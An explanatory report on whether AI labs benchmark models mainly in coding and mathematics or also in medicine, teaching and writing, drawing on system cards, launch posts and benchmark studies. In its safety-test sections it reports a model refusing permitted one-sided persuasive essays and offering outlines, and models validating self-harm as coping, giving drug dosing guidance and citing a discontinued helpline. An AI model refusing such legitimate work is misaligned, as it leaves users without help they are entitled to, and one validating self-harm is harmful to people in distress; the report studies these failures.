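# Do AI labs test general-purpose models in medicine, teaching and writing, or mainly in coding and mathematics?

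## How AI models are tested before release

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text, such as answers to questions, essays, lesson plans and program code. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called AI labs. They sell their models as general-purpose tools, so one customer may use a model to draft a contract while another uses the same model to comment on a blood test. No customer can try a new model on every kind of work before paying, so people judge it largely by its scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare models.

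Labs publish these scores in a launch post and a system card. The launch post announces the model, usually with a table of selected results. The system card is a longer document released with the model that contains safety tests and often capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. About 40 of those pages cover what the model can do, and most of the rest cover risks and safeguards.

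### From training to launch post

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from web pages, other public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with the manners and limits the lab wants. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test several of them. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, Anthropic examines both the snapshots it might release and trends during training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026. The specialists who tested that model for weapons knowledge used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards. Anthropic did not compare that snapshot directly with the finished model, but expected the two to be very similar. The benchmark scores in the capabilities chapter of the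 Fable 5.1 card all come from the final snapshot.

Many of the tests are the lab's own, and outsiders never see the tasks, so they have to trust that the tests are sound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post from September 2026, lists internal tests of design, data science, database migration and medicinal chemistry. The model scored 49.3% on the medicinal chemistry test. Anthropic also keeps many of its life-science tests private and gives a short description of each.

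Some testing involves ordinary users. Before releasing its September model, Anthropic ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and sampled roughly 20,000 conversations each from its chat service and its coding tool. The statistics it drew from them for its chapter on "model welfare" measure the model's apparent mood, not the quality of its advice.

Labs also test models for safety, and the results can change the product. Anthropic's policy experts noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. Before launch, the company added wording against this to the system prompt, the instructions its chat service gives the model before every conversation. Anthropic says this only partly fixed the problem.

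Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house, but it also gives outside groups access to different versions of a model and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. Two recurring testers are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Much of their work reported in Anthropic's cards concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's November model, which again includes testing by both groups. In his view, Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on the gravest risks and then decides by feel, though he thinks most of its decisions are good.

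Other outsiders test capabilities and publish the results themselves. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the larger of OpenAI's two new models behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It came out on November 17, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). These scores are a partial check on the labs, because the labs do not choose which ones are published.

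A lab chooses what goes into its own documents. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. They describe these benchmarks as a curated subset, unlikely to match the full set of tests that the companies run internally. The announcements for 27 of the models named no benchmarks, though the developers presumably tested those models too.

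The same caution applies to individual tests, which may have been run even if a card omits them. Anthropic gave GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, a section in the June card but none in the September card. Yet the table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra includes a score of 93.7% for the September model, so somebody had run the test. The evidence on writing is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer communicators than earlier versions, so people did pay attention to how the models express themselves. However, the benchmark table on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, has no row for writing.

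When a lab reports no results for a domain, it may or may not have tested the model there. If the lab omits the domain from one release to the next, that gives some indication of what it wants buyers to compare, but it is poor evidence of how good the model is.

A count of tests based on system cards alone would make OpenAI look less interested in everyday work than it is. Its GPT-6.2 card gives much of its space to abilities that could do great damage, in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings for professional work, computer use and code. Anthropic's June launch post, by contrast, refers readers to the system card for the detailed safety and capability tests.

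### Multiple choice, hidden tests and open questions

Nearly all the benchmarks in these documents take one of three forms, or mix them. The oldest is the multiple-choice question. An invented medical example:

> A 30-year-old woman with heavy periods is tired all the time. Her red blood cells are small and pale, and her ferritin is low. What is the most likely cause? (A) Vitamin B12 deficiency (B) Iron deficiency (C) An underactive thyroid (D) Kidney disease

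A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice questions in seconds by comparing letters. Specialists call such answers machine-checkable. On a test with four options, a model that guesses will get about a quarter of them right, so a score of 25% shows no knowledge. A general test of this form can also hide how well a model does in medicine. Global MMLU, for instance, covers many school, university and professional subjects in 42 languages, and Anthropic reports a single average for Fable 5.1, 94.0%.

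In the second form, the model writes a program that has to pass tests the model has not seen. For example, if the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, the hidden tests might check that it returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, returns 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2, and gives a clear error message for an empty list. A function that picks the middle item without sorting the list will fail. Real tasks are far bigger. ProgramBench gives the model a finished program and its manual, without the source code, and asks for a rebuilt version that behaves the same way. Across its 200 tasks, more than 247,000 automatic checks measure how closely the rebuilt programs match the originals. The model can write its code in any way, and the marking needs no human judgment.

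Open-ended requests have no answer key of that sort. Someone might write: "My father is 78 and takes a blood thinner. He fell this morning but says he feels fine. Should I do anything?" A good reply would ask whether he hit his head, explain that blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely, and urge a prompt medical check even though he feels fine. Good replies could vary in length and tone, and two doctors might disagree about which is better. Benchmarks for such requests usually rely on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a second language model that grades the answer against it. The choice of grading model can affect the score. On HealthBench Professional, a test built on conversations that physicians wrote, Anthropic reports 62.1% for Fable 5.1, while OpenAI got 58.1% for the same model using a different grading model.

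### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability test measures how well a model does a task, while a safety test measures whether it avoids causing or assisting harm. The two are closely related in health, and people easily confuse them. For example, a capability test might check whether a model can work out from a list of symptoms that a patient probably has appendicitis, and a safety test might check whether it avoids encouraging a desperate person to hurt themselves. A model could be excellent at one and bad at the other.

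Anthropic reports its mental-health tests in the chapter on safeguards and its healthcare benchmarks some 130 pages later, under capabilities. A new model can do better on one kind of test and worse on the other. On HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% before any correction for the length of its answers, up from 61.2% for Fable 5. But when the models were tested without a system prompt on risky requests about disordered eating, the share of harmless answers fell from 97.88% for Fable 5 to 95.69% for Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's own chat service, both models gave harmless answers more than 99% of the time.

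Fable 5.1's results on self-harm tests depended heavily on the set-up. Without a system prompt, it answered harmlessly 99.3% of the time when given a single message about suicide or self-harm that could signal risk. Anthropic also runs longer conversations, in which another of its models plays a troubled user from a script by its policy experts. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of these conversations without a system prompt (plus or minus 14 points) and 94% with the chat service's system prompt. A company that builds its own counselling app on the model without that prompt would start from the lower figure.

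Anthropic also counts how often a model refuses harmless questions on the same topics, because a model could score perfectly on harmlessness by refusing to discuss them at all. For self-harm, the refusal rate was below half a percent. The user in the long conversations is simulated by a machine, and none of these tests measure whether a distressed person feels better afterwards or goes to see a doctor.

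### What can make a score misleading

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 met more of the criteria for correct code as it spent more effort on each task, but its overall score fell above medium effort. This happened because the model had begun to add small extras, and the benchmark fails any change to a file outside the task, even a helpful one. The fall is a defect if the score is supposed to show who writes correct code, but a real finding if it is supposed to show whose work a project could accept without editing. The medical question about iron deficiency raises the same difficulty, since it gives every relevant fact in three sentences, while a doctor has to draw those facts out of a patient who may not know which ones matter. Baack and colleagues found a mismatch on a larger scale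 in the benchmarks they class as "general knowledge application", which are said to measure knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly use questions from science and engineering, and above all from mathematics.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is close to saturation, with all six models in OpenAI's September table scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, so no later model can score higher. Anthropic judged that one of its safety tests, on automated influence campaigns, appeared saturated, and partly for that reason called the result for its September model inconclusive. A perfect score may mean that the model has mastered the work, or only that the questions were too easy and the lab needs a new test.

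A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model's score then partly reflects memory, like that of a student who has seen the exam in advance. Most popular benchmarks are easy to contaminate because their questions are public and never change. Testing on newly published material can help, but even that material may be in the training data. Anthropic tested its September model on 49 mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, and the model's training data also ran up to that month. The company had not checked for overlap and wrote that it could not rule out some contamination.

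OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench, which used security flaws that were already public, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, down from 100% on the original, and its predecessor scored 5.5%, down from 78.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure contamination, but it does show that a model can score perfectly on old material and do much worse on new material. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, credits Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the system cards it reviewed.

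The results that AI labs report are part of the evidence on whether they test general-purpose models in medicine, teaching and writing, or mainly in coding and mathematics. These results show the subjects on which the labs want buyers to compare them. The design of the tests matters as much, because a result labelled "health" may come from exam questions or from long conversations, marked by doctors or by another model. Researchers also run trials in which patients, clinicians, students and readers use the models, and record whether these people end up better off.

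## What the labs report when they release a model

Baack and colleagues made the widest count of the benchmarks that labs publicise, finding 231 different benchmarks in the 139 model launches they studied from 2025. They covered 11 developers, chosen for their rank in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and for their place among the notable models in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

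### The launches of 2025

The developers' labels were little help in sorting the benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, yet only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues therefore grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they wanted to measure, using 22 categories that can overlap.

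The health and writing style categories each contain two benchmarks, all from 2025, and there is no category for teaching. The paper's yearly counts and percentages imply totals of 51 benchmarks for mathematics, 45 for general reasoning and knowledge, and 25 for coding. Baack and colleagues define the writing category by how well a model's style matches the preferences of a language model acting as judge.

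To rank benchmarks by popularity, the researchers multiplied the number of developers that named each benchmark by the number of releases that named it, and took the square root. This keeps one company with dozens of releases from deciding the ranking. A benchmark that one developer named in 36 releases would score 6, while one that nine developers named in 16 releases would score 12. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, came first and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. GPQA Diamond was second and LiveCodeBench third.

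Of the 15 most popular benchmarks, ten are categorized as mathematics and three as coding. Baack and colleagues put mathematics at 41.7% and coding at 12.5%, but these are shares of category labels, not of announcements. The 15 benchmarks have 24 labels between them because some have more than one.

Even that overstates mathematics, because only four of the ten test mathematics alone: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and MATH. The other six are broad knowledge tests. Baack and colleagues also label these as mathematics because, they write, all six include it as a subject. But one of the six, GPQA Diamond, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology by their breakdown. On a stricter count, seven of the 15 test mathematics or coding, six test broad knowledge, and the other two test short factual answers and instruction following. None is a test of medicine, teaching or writing.

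Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. Even HMMT 2025, which ranked fifteenth, appeared in only 16.0% of announcements. A buyer who wants to compare models on a subject with only two benchmarks may well find no test that two companies both report. Developers fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. OpenAI created HealthBench, which Anthropic now also reports.

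As 2025 went on, labs highlighted mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often in their announcements, and tests of agents more often. In these tests, a model plans and uses software tools over many steps. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning dated from that year.

The study covers only one year. One researcher assigned all the categories and the others reviewed them, so the study has no measure of agreement between independent annotators. It also leaves out system cards, which matters most for medicine because Anthropic puts healthcare results in its system cards, and a count of announcements can miss them.

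### Medicine inside the general tests

The 2025 announcements did cover medicine indirectly, through broad knowledge tests. Of these announcements, 74.5% named at least one of five such tests: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues sorted the roughly 42,000 questions in these tests by subject. Science accounts for 30.4%, the humanities and social sciences for 18.8%, business for 12.1%, technology and engineering for 11.6%, health and medicine for 11.5%, law for 7.3%, and art and design for 3.1%. The breakdown does not list education as a separate subject.

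Mathematics makes up about a third of the science questions, which supports the authors' view that tests of "general" knowledge lean towards science. But the five tests contain more questions on health and medicine (4,872) than on mathematics (4,395), so medicine is better represented than that view suggests. Mathematics is still tested more overall because dozens of other benchmarks cover only mathematics.

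Labs normally publish one average for a whole test, so a buyer learns very little from its medical questions. Health accounts for 7% of MMLU-Pro, for example, so a model could get every health question wrong and still score 93%. Medicine makes up 17% of MMMU, which combines text with images, and none of GPQA Diamond. MMMU was the second most popular benchmark among Western developers but the thirtieth among Chinese ones.

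The quality of the questions is also a problem. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. More than 60% of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues collected came after that review, so the finding does not seem to have deterred developers from citing the test.

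### What the documents of 2026 contain

The table below counts the tests in four documents from 2026. For OpenAI's launch post and Anthropic's product page, each row in the benchmark table counts as one test. For Anthropic's two system cards, each heading in the capabilities chapter counts as one. So four versions of a coding benchmark under a single heading count as one test, but a test repeated with several copies of the model working together counts as an additional test. Many tests, such as those of computer use or chart reading, don't belong to any of the subjects listed.

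| Subject | Anthropic, Fable 5 card (June) | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card (September) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra post (September) | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 product page (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 50 | 35 | 40 | 14 |
| Coding | 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Life-science research | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Law and finance | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
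| Prose writing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four includes a test of teaching or prose writing. Coding is still well covered, but mathematics gets fewer tests than it did. Anthropic's June card had three mathematics tests, including problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and its September card had one. The September card therefore has more headings for healthcare than for mathematics. "Mainly coding and mathematics" fairly describes the 2025 launches, but by late 2026 the labs were mainly reporting results in coding, science and office work.

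The labs still publicise their models' mathematics, but in other ways. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI presented two new results on prime numbers. One is a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound from 246 to 240. The post reports no comparable results in caring for patients or teaching children. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it announced that they had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that they had rewritten it so that a computer can check every step.

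The table has one row for medicine, HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5%. That gain is weak support for OpenAI's description of the model as a "major advance" for health, at least compared with the gain on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. Three points may be harder to gain on one test than on the other, though. OpenAI took the trouble to run the three Claude models itself on the health test, so that row is one of only seven in the table with a score for all six models.

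That row is one of four tests under the heading "Science and Health". The other three test genetics, medicinal chemistry and life-science research rather than medical practice. A model that does well on them might help a company find a drug, but the scores are little guide to how it would answer a patient who asks whether to stop taking a medication.

OpenAI's heading for professional work has seven rows, including tests of business software, computer-aided design, web research and data science. One tests how accurately a model transcribes printed sheet music for string quartets. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.84 on it, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes the model as good at producing clear documents in a customer's own writing style, but no row in the table supports this. The post quotes an executive at Cognition, a coding company, who praises the model's writing in reports on software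 tests. For law, the post gives no score either, only praise from Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. Customers' praise is some evidence, but OpenAI chose whom to quote, and praise can't be repeated on a rival's model the way a test can.

The coverage in Anthropic's cards can change quickly. The June card had three healthcare tests (HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and HealthAdminBench, which covers administration), a test of legal work and separate sections on finance. The September card dropped HealthAdminBench, the finance sections and two of the three mathematics tests, but had one more coding test. The card for Claude Opus 5, a model released between those two, also lists healthcare among the domains tested. Medicine is thus a regular but small part of Anthropic's testing, taking up two of the 56 pages on capabilities in the June card. The same chapter includes GDPval-AA,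 which draws its tasks from many occupations and gives a single score for all of them.

The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 does not include healthcare. Anthropic describes uses in coding, agents, scientific research, data analysis, finance and design. It mentions teaching only once, in the passage on design, where it says the model can make educational videos. Part of the reason is that Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical work and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday tasks. Anthropic has usually put healthcare results in its system cards, so their absence from a sales page shows only that it did not lead with them. Three of the table's 14 rows give the score of Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards, which organisations have to apply for, so members of the public cannot buy the performance shown in cybersecurity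 or protein design.

All four documents come from two American companies. The headings in OpenAI's later launch post, for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, fit the same pattern. Anthropic's November table includes scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven of the 14 benchmarks. Gemini beats Fable 5.2 on one of them, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic chose those benchmarks, so they don't show what Google reports.

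In the 2025 ranking by Baack and colleagues, the five benchmarks most popular with Chinese developers were LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench Verified. Four of these test coding or mathematics, compared with three of the five most popular with Western developers.

### Safety tests for people in distress

Labs also test how models treat vulnerable people, but they report the results in system cards and their supplements, and rarely in launch announcements. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in the 2025 announcements that addressed bias or potential harms. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has six rows under the heading "Alignment", which cover things like whether the model oversteps its permissions while using a computer, but none involves a person in distress.

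OpenAI introduced two of these tests in 2025, in a supplement to the GPT-5 system card. The first covers mental health, particularly conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The second covers emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Language models grade the answers, and the score is the share that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. Between the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5, the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976.

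OpenAI builds this kind of test set from difficult examples and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the August figure does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three-quarters of all such conversations. The October figure also calls for caution, because OpenAI created the tests for the same launch as the improved model, and they may cover the problems it had just been working on better than those it had missed. With GPT-5.1, the company made both tests part of its standard safety review before release, so later models can at least be compared on them.

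In Anthropic's long simulated conversations about self-harm, a grader scores the whole conversation against a rubric for that risk. The rubrics for different subjects vary in difficulty, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores across them. For example, scores of 60% on self-harm and 90% on child safety would not show that a model handles self-harm worse.

The June 2026 models appeared to do worse on this test than their predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that, without a system prompt, Mythos 5 behaved appropriately throughout 54% of the conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, scored 58%. Each score has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, and the ranges overlap, so the scores alone are not enough to establish a decline.

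The policy experts who read the transcripts found mixed differences between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Anthropic notes that clinicians disagree about this advice and that it has not been shown to reduce the urge. Mythos 5 was also quicker to name a condition, such as depression, that the user had not mentioned. It responded better when users said that nothing would ever change. Mythos Preview had sometimes agreed with them, but Mythos 5 more reliably acknowledged the feeling without endorsing the belief.

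Anthropic dealt with most of this through the system prompt on its own chat service, claude.ai. With the new wording, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96% of the conversations, a gain far larger than the margins of error. The prompt also put Fable 5 ahead of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 96% to 82%. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 led by 74% to 58%. Any ranking of models on this subject therefore depends on which product a person is using.

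The new wording made the model suggest substitutes and offer unprompted diagnoses less often, but it did less to reduce the model's validation of self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic wrote in June that it was considering a fix in training for future models. In September, Fable 5.1 still showed the same fault, and its score without a system prompt was almost unchanged at 60%. Companies that build their own products on these models have to write their own instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add similar safeguards.

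Because simulated conversations start from nothing, Anthropic uses real ones to test whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. It takes conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users have shared through its feedback button, and has the new model continue from the middle. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which sometimes handled the situation badly. These replies appear to the new model as its own, and it tends to stay consistent with them, so changing course is harder than starting well. The method uses the words of real people in difficulty, which no scripted user can fully imitate. However, these people were answering an older model, and the test includes only those who pressed the button.

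For disordered eating, Anthropic scores only single messages. Policy experts read longer conversations but don't score them. In June, they noticed that Mythos 5 more often brought up body mass index and calorie counts after a user had disclosed restrictive eating. The model was mostly trying to persuade the user that the pattern was disordered, but Anthropic wanted it to avoid such figures. The June card also notes that the model may still recommend a discontinued helpline when it runs without the claude.ai system prompt, which directs users to a working one. That is a serious error for someone seeking help, and a harmlessness score might not detect it.

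Safety tests on drug use can conflict with an ordinary idea of helpfulness. Mythos 5 tended to give specific guidance on illegal substances when it judged that the user would take them anyway. Anthropic says the line between reducing harm and enabling it is difficult to draw. Before launch, the company instructed the model on its chat service to withhold doses, timing and drug combinations even in that situation, but to still give information that could save a life in the moment. A doctor or outreach worker might draw the line elsewhere, so a better score on this test partly reflects closer agreement with Anthropic's policy.

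### Children and essays

The safety tests closest to teaching are those on child safety, but the results in the June card mainly concern sexual exploitation and grooming. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, and businesses that offer its models to minors have to follow additional rules. Fable 5 handled every harmful single message safely. It behaved appropriately in 88% of the longer conversations without a system prompt and 96% on claude.ai, which uses one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on claude.ai (85%) than without a system prompt (92%).

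In one test scenario, a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, as a teacher or parent might. Mythos 5 identified the potential for misuse and added warnings, but still gave specific examples of what abusers say. Anthropic counts this as something to improve, though the case is hard to judge because a protective adult could find those examples useful. Scores of this kind matter a lot to a school, but they do not show how the model talks to a 13-year-old stuck on fractions, or whether the child learns anything.

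The closest the June card comes to testing writing is a measure of political even-handedness. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair taking opposite sides. Another Claude model checks whether both sides got answers of similar depth and quality, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and how often the model refused. Fable 5 refused more often than other recent models, mostly when users asked for a one-sided persuasive essay or for its own opinion. In many of these cases it wrote a short outline followed by counterarguments instead of the full essay, which a debating student who has to argue one side would find unhelpful. Because the test compares the quality of the two essays with each other, it can detect when one is worse but not when both are equally dull.

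According to the same card, Mythos 5 expresses a stronger preference for creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. That finding comes from Anthropic's research on model welfare, and the capabilities chapter has no test of the stories the model writes.

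## Why coding and mathematics are measured most

Tests of coding and mathematics are cheap to run and give a result almost at once, and the same kind of test can also train the model. AI labs also have commercial reasons to test coding, since programmers use their products heavily and a model that codes well speeds up the labs' own research. The evidence for the technical reasons is fairly direct, but the evidence for the commercial ones is circumstantial because it shows how people use the models, not how labs choose their tests.

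### Answers a program can mark

A lab can compare two snapshots of a model on programming tasks without paying anyone to mark the results. The 247,000 checks in ProgramBench use computing time, but nobody has to read the code. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations. If a physician spent five minutes marking each reply, each snapshot would take about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. Instead, physicians wrote HealthBench's marking criteria once, and a language model applies them.

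Testing a model's teaching takes even longer. Researchers need pupils, a comparison group and probably a term of lessons to find out whether the model helps pupils learn. A school that began such a trial with Fable 5.1 in September 2026 would still have been waiting for results when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November. The school could learn a lot about AI tutoring from the trial, but the results would come too late for either model's launch post.

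Ease of marking can't be the whole explanation, though, because a program can mark the question about iron deficiency as easily as a sum. Coding tests are also closer to the work itself. Code that passes its tests may be nearly ready to use, even if someone still has to tidy it up, while a multiple-choice score is only an indirect measure of how well a model could do a doctor's work.

Researchers who study benchmarks have also blamed convenience. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, looking for tests that a government office could rely on. None met all their criteria, which included realistic tasks and figures for cost and fairness. They suspect that designers follow "paths of least resistance" by relying on computer science conventions and available data. They also cite an estimate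 that over 80% of benchmarks report only exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to the key, which is suitable for arithmetic but not for lesson plans.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared agent benchmarks with the American labour market and reached a similar view. They attribute the emphasis on programming to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers prefer tasks that are easy to state and verify. Neither group tested this explanation, for example by measuring how easily a program can check the work in each field. The explanation fits the pattern well, but so would some of the commercial reasons.

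### Tests that also train the model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. When a program can check the answers, the training works like this:

1. The lab gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write a batch of attempts, for example 16.
2. A program compares each answer with the key, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
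3. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the batch. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), it subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
4. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that attempts with a positive value become more likely and the others less likely. The cycle then repeats with new problems.

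If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A lab therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others, each with an answer that a program can check. Mathematics and coding provide many of these problems. People who build them for training can build a benchmark in much the same way.

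Human marking would be impractical at this scale. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tried to extend the method to medicine and science. Their medical training set has about 20,000 questions, and they had the model generate 16 answers to each, so one pass produces about 320,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, a physician working full time would need about 13 years to mark them.

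One way around this is to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to reward superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need many human comparisons. They replaced the answer key with a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and used a language model to judge whether an answer met them. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

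For the question about the 78-year-old father who fell while on a blood thinner, an invented rubric might have four criteria: the reply should urge a prompt medical check (essential, weight 1.0), ask whether he hit his head (important, 0.7), list warning signs to watch for (optional, 0.3) and avoid telling him to stop his medicine on his own (a pitfall, 0.9). A reply that does everything except ask about his head scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. A mathematics problem with one right answer is the simplest case, because its rubric needs only one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10, which did best overall.

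They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training:

| Basis of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
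| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from giving the judge a good answer to compare with, which added 7.8 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that comparison, but the gap is only 0.3 points. The better rubrics added three or four points. The most important result for cost is that rubrics a model derived from reference answers did at least as well as those written by people. Someone still has to supply a good answer, however. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than a rubric for each question.

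In the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards in training and marked the final test, so a model could gain partly by learning what that judge scores highly. Training with rubrics on science questions also raised scores on GPQA Diamond, by up to 7% in relative terms over training on marks the judge gave without rubrics. That test has an answer key, so at least some of the improvement was real.

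*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics in testing and training. It describes a "verification gap" between subjects like mathematics, where a program can supply the reward, and open-ended work, where it can't. One chapter covers what can go wrong, including badly written criteria, judges that misapply them and attacks that exploit them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a conference on AI in finance, adds feedback from subject experts to rubric-based training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites two earlier methods for writing, Writing-Zero and RLMR. RLMR combines several kinds of reward to train models in creative writing.

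Rubrics weaken the technical case for concentrating on code and mathematics. A lab that pays physicians to write grading criteria can now use those criteria for both testing and training, which may be one reason why healthcare appears in the labs' documents and teaching does not. Rubrics can assess only part of teaching. A judge can decide whether an explanation of fractions is clear and correct, but not whether the pupil can still add fractions a month later.

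### Paying users and the labs' own research

Anthropic's usage data suggest that programmers are unusually valuable customers. In its March report on the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations and requests from one week in February. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on claude.ai, more than those from any other occupational group. Coding was also moving to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. They pay for it by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word.

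People also choose more expensive models for programming. On claude.ai, they used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but 12% of tutors' tasks. The June edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A company that charges by the token can therefore earn very little from a question about medicines, even when the answer is worth a lot to the person asking.

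These figures measure use, not income, and many users pay a flat subscription. They make a commercial motive for testing code plausible but don't show how strong it is. They also do little to explain why labs test mathematics, since few customers need a model to solve competition problems. Prestige may be a bigger reason for testing mathematics. Baack and colleagues studied the papers behind the five most popular tests of general knowledge and found that many present high scores as progress towards artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the range of a human mind. Hard mathematics fits that claim because people already associate it with intelligence. AI companies also write more of the tests themselves. People in industry made up 43.9% of benchmark authors across the whole study, and 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025.

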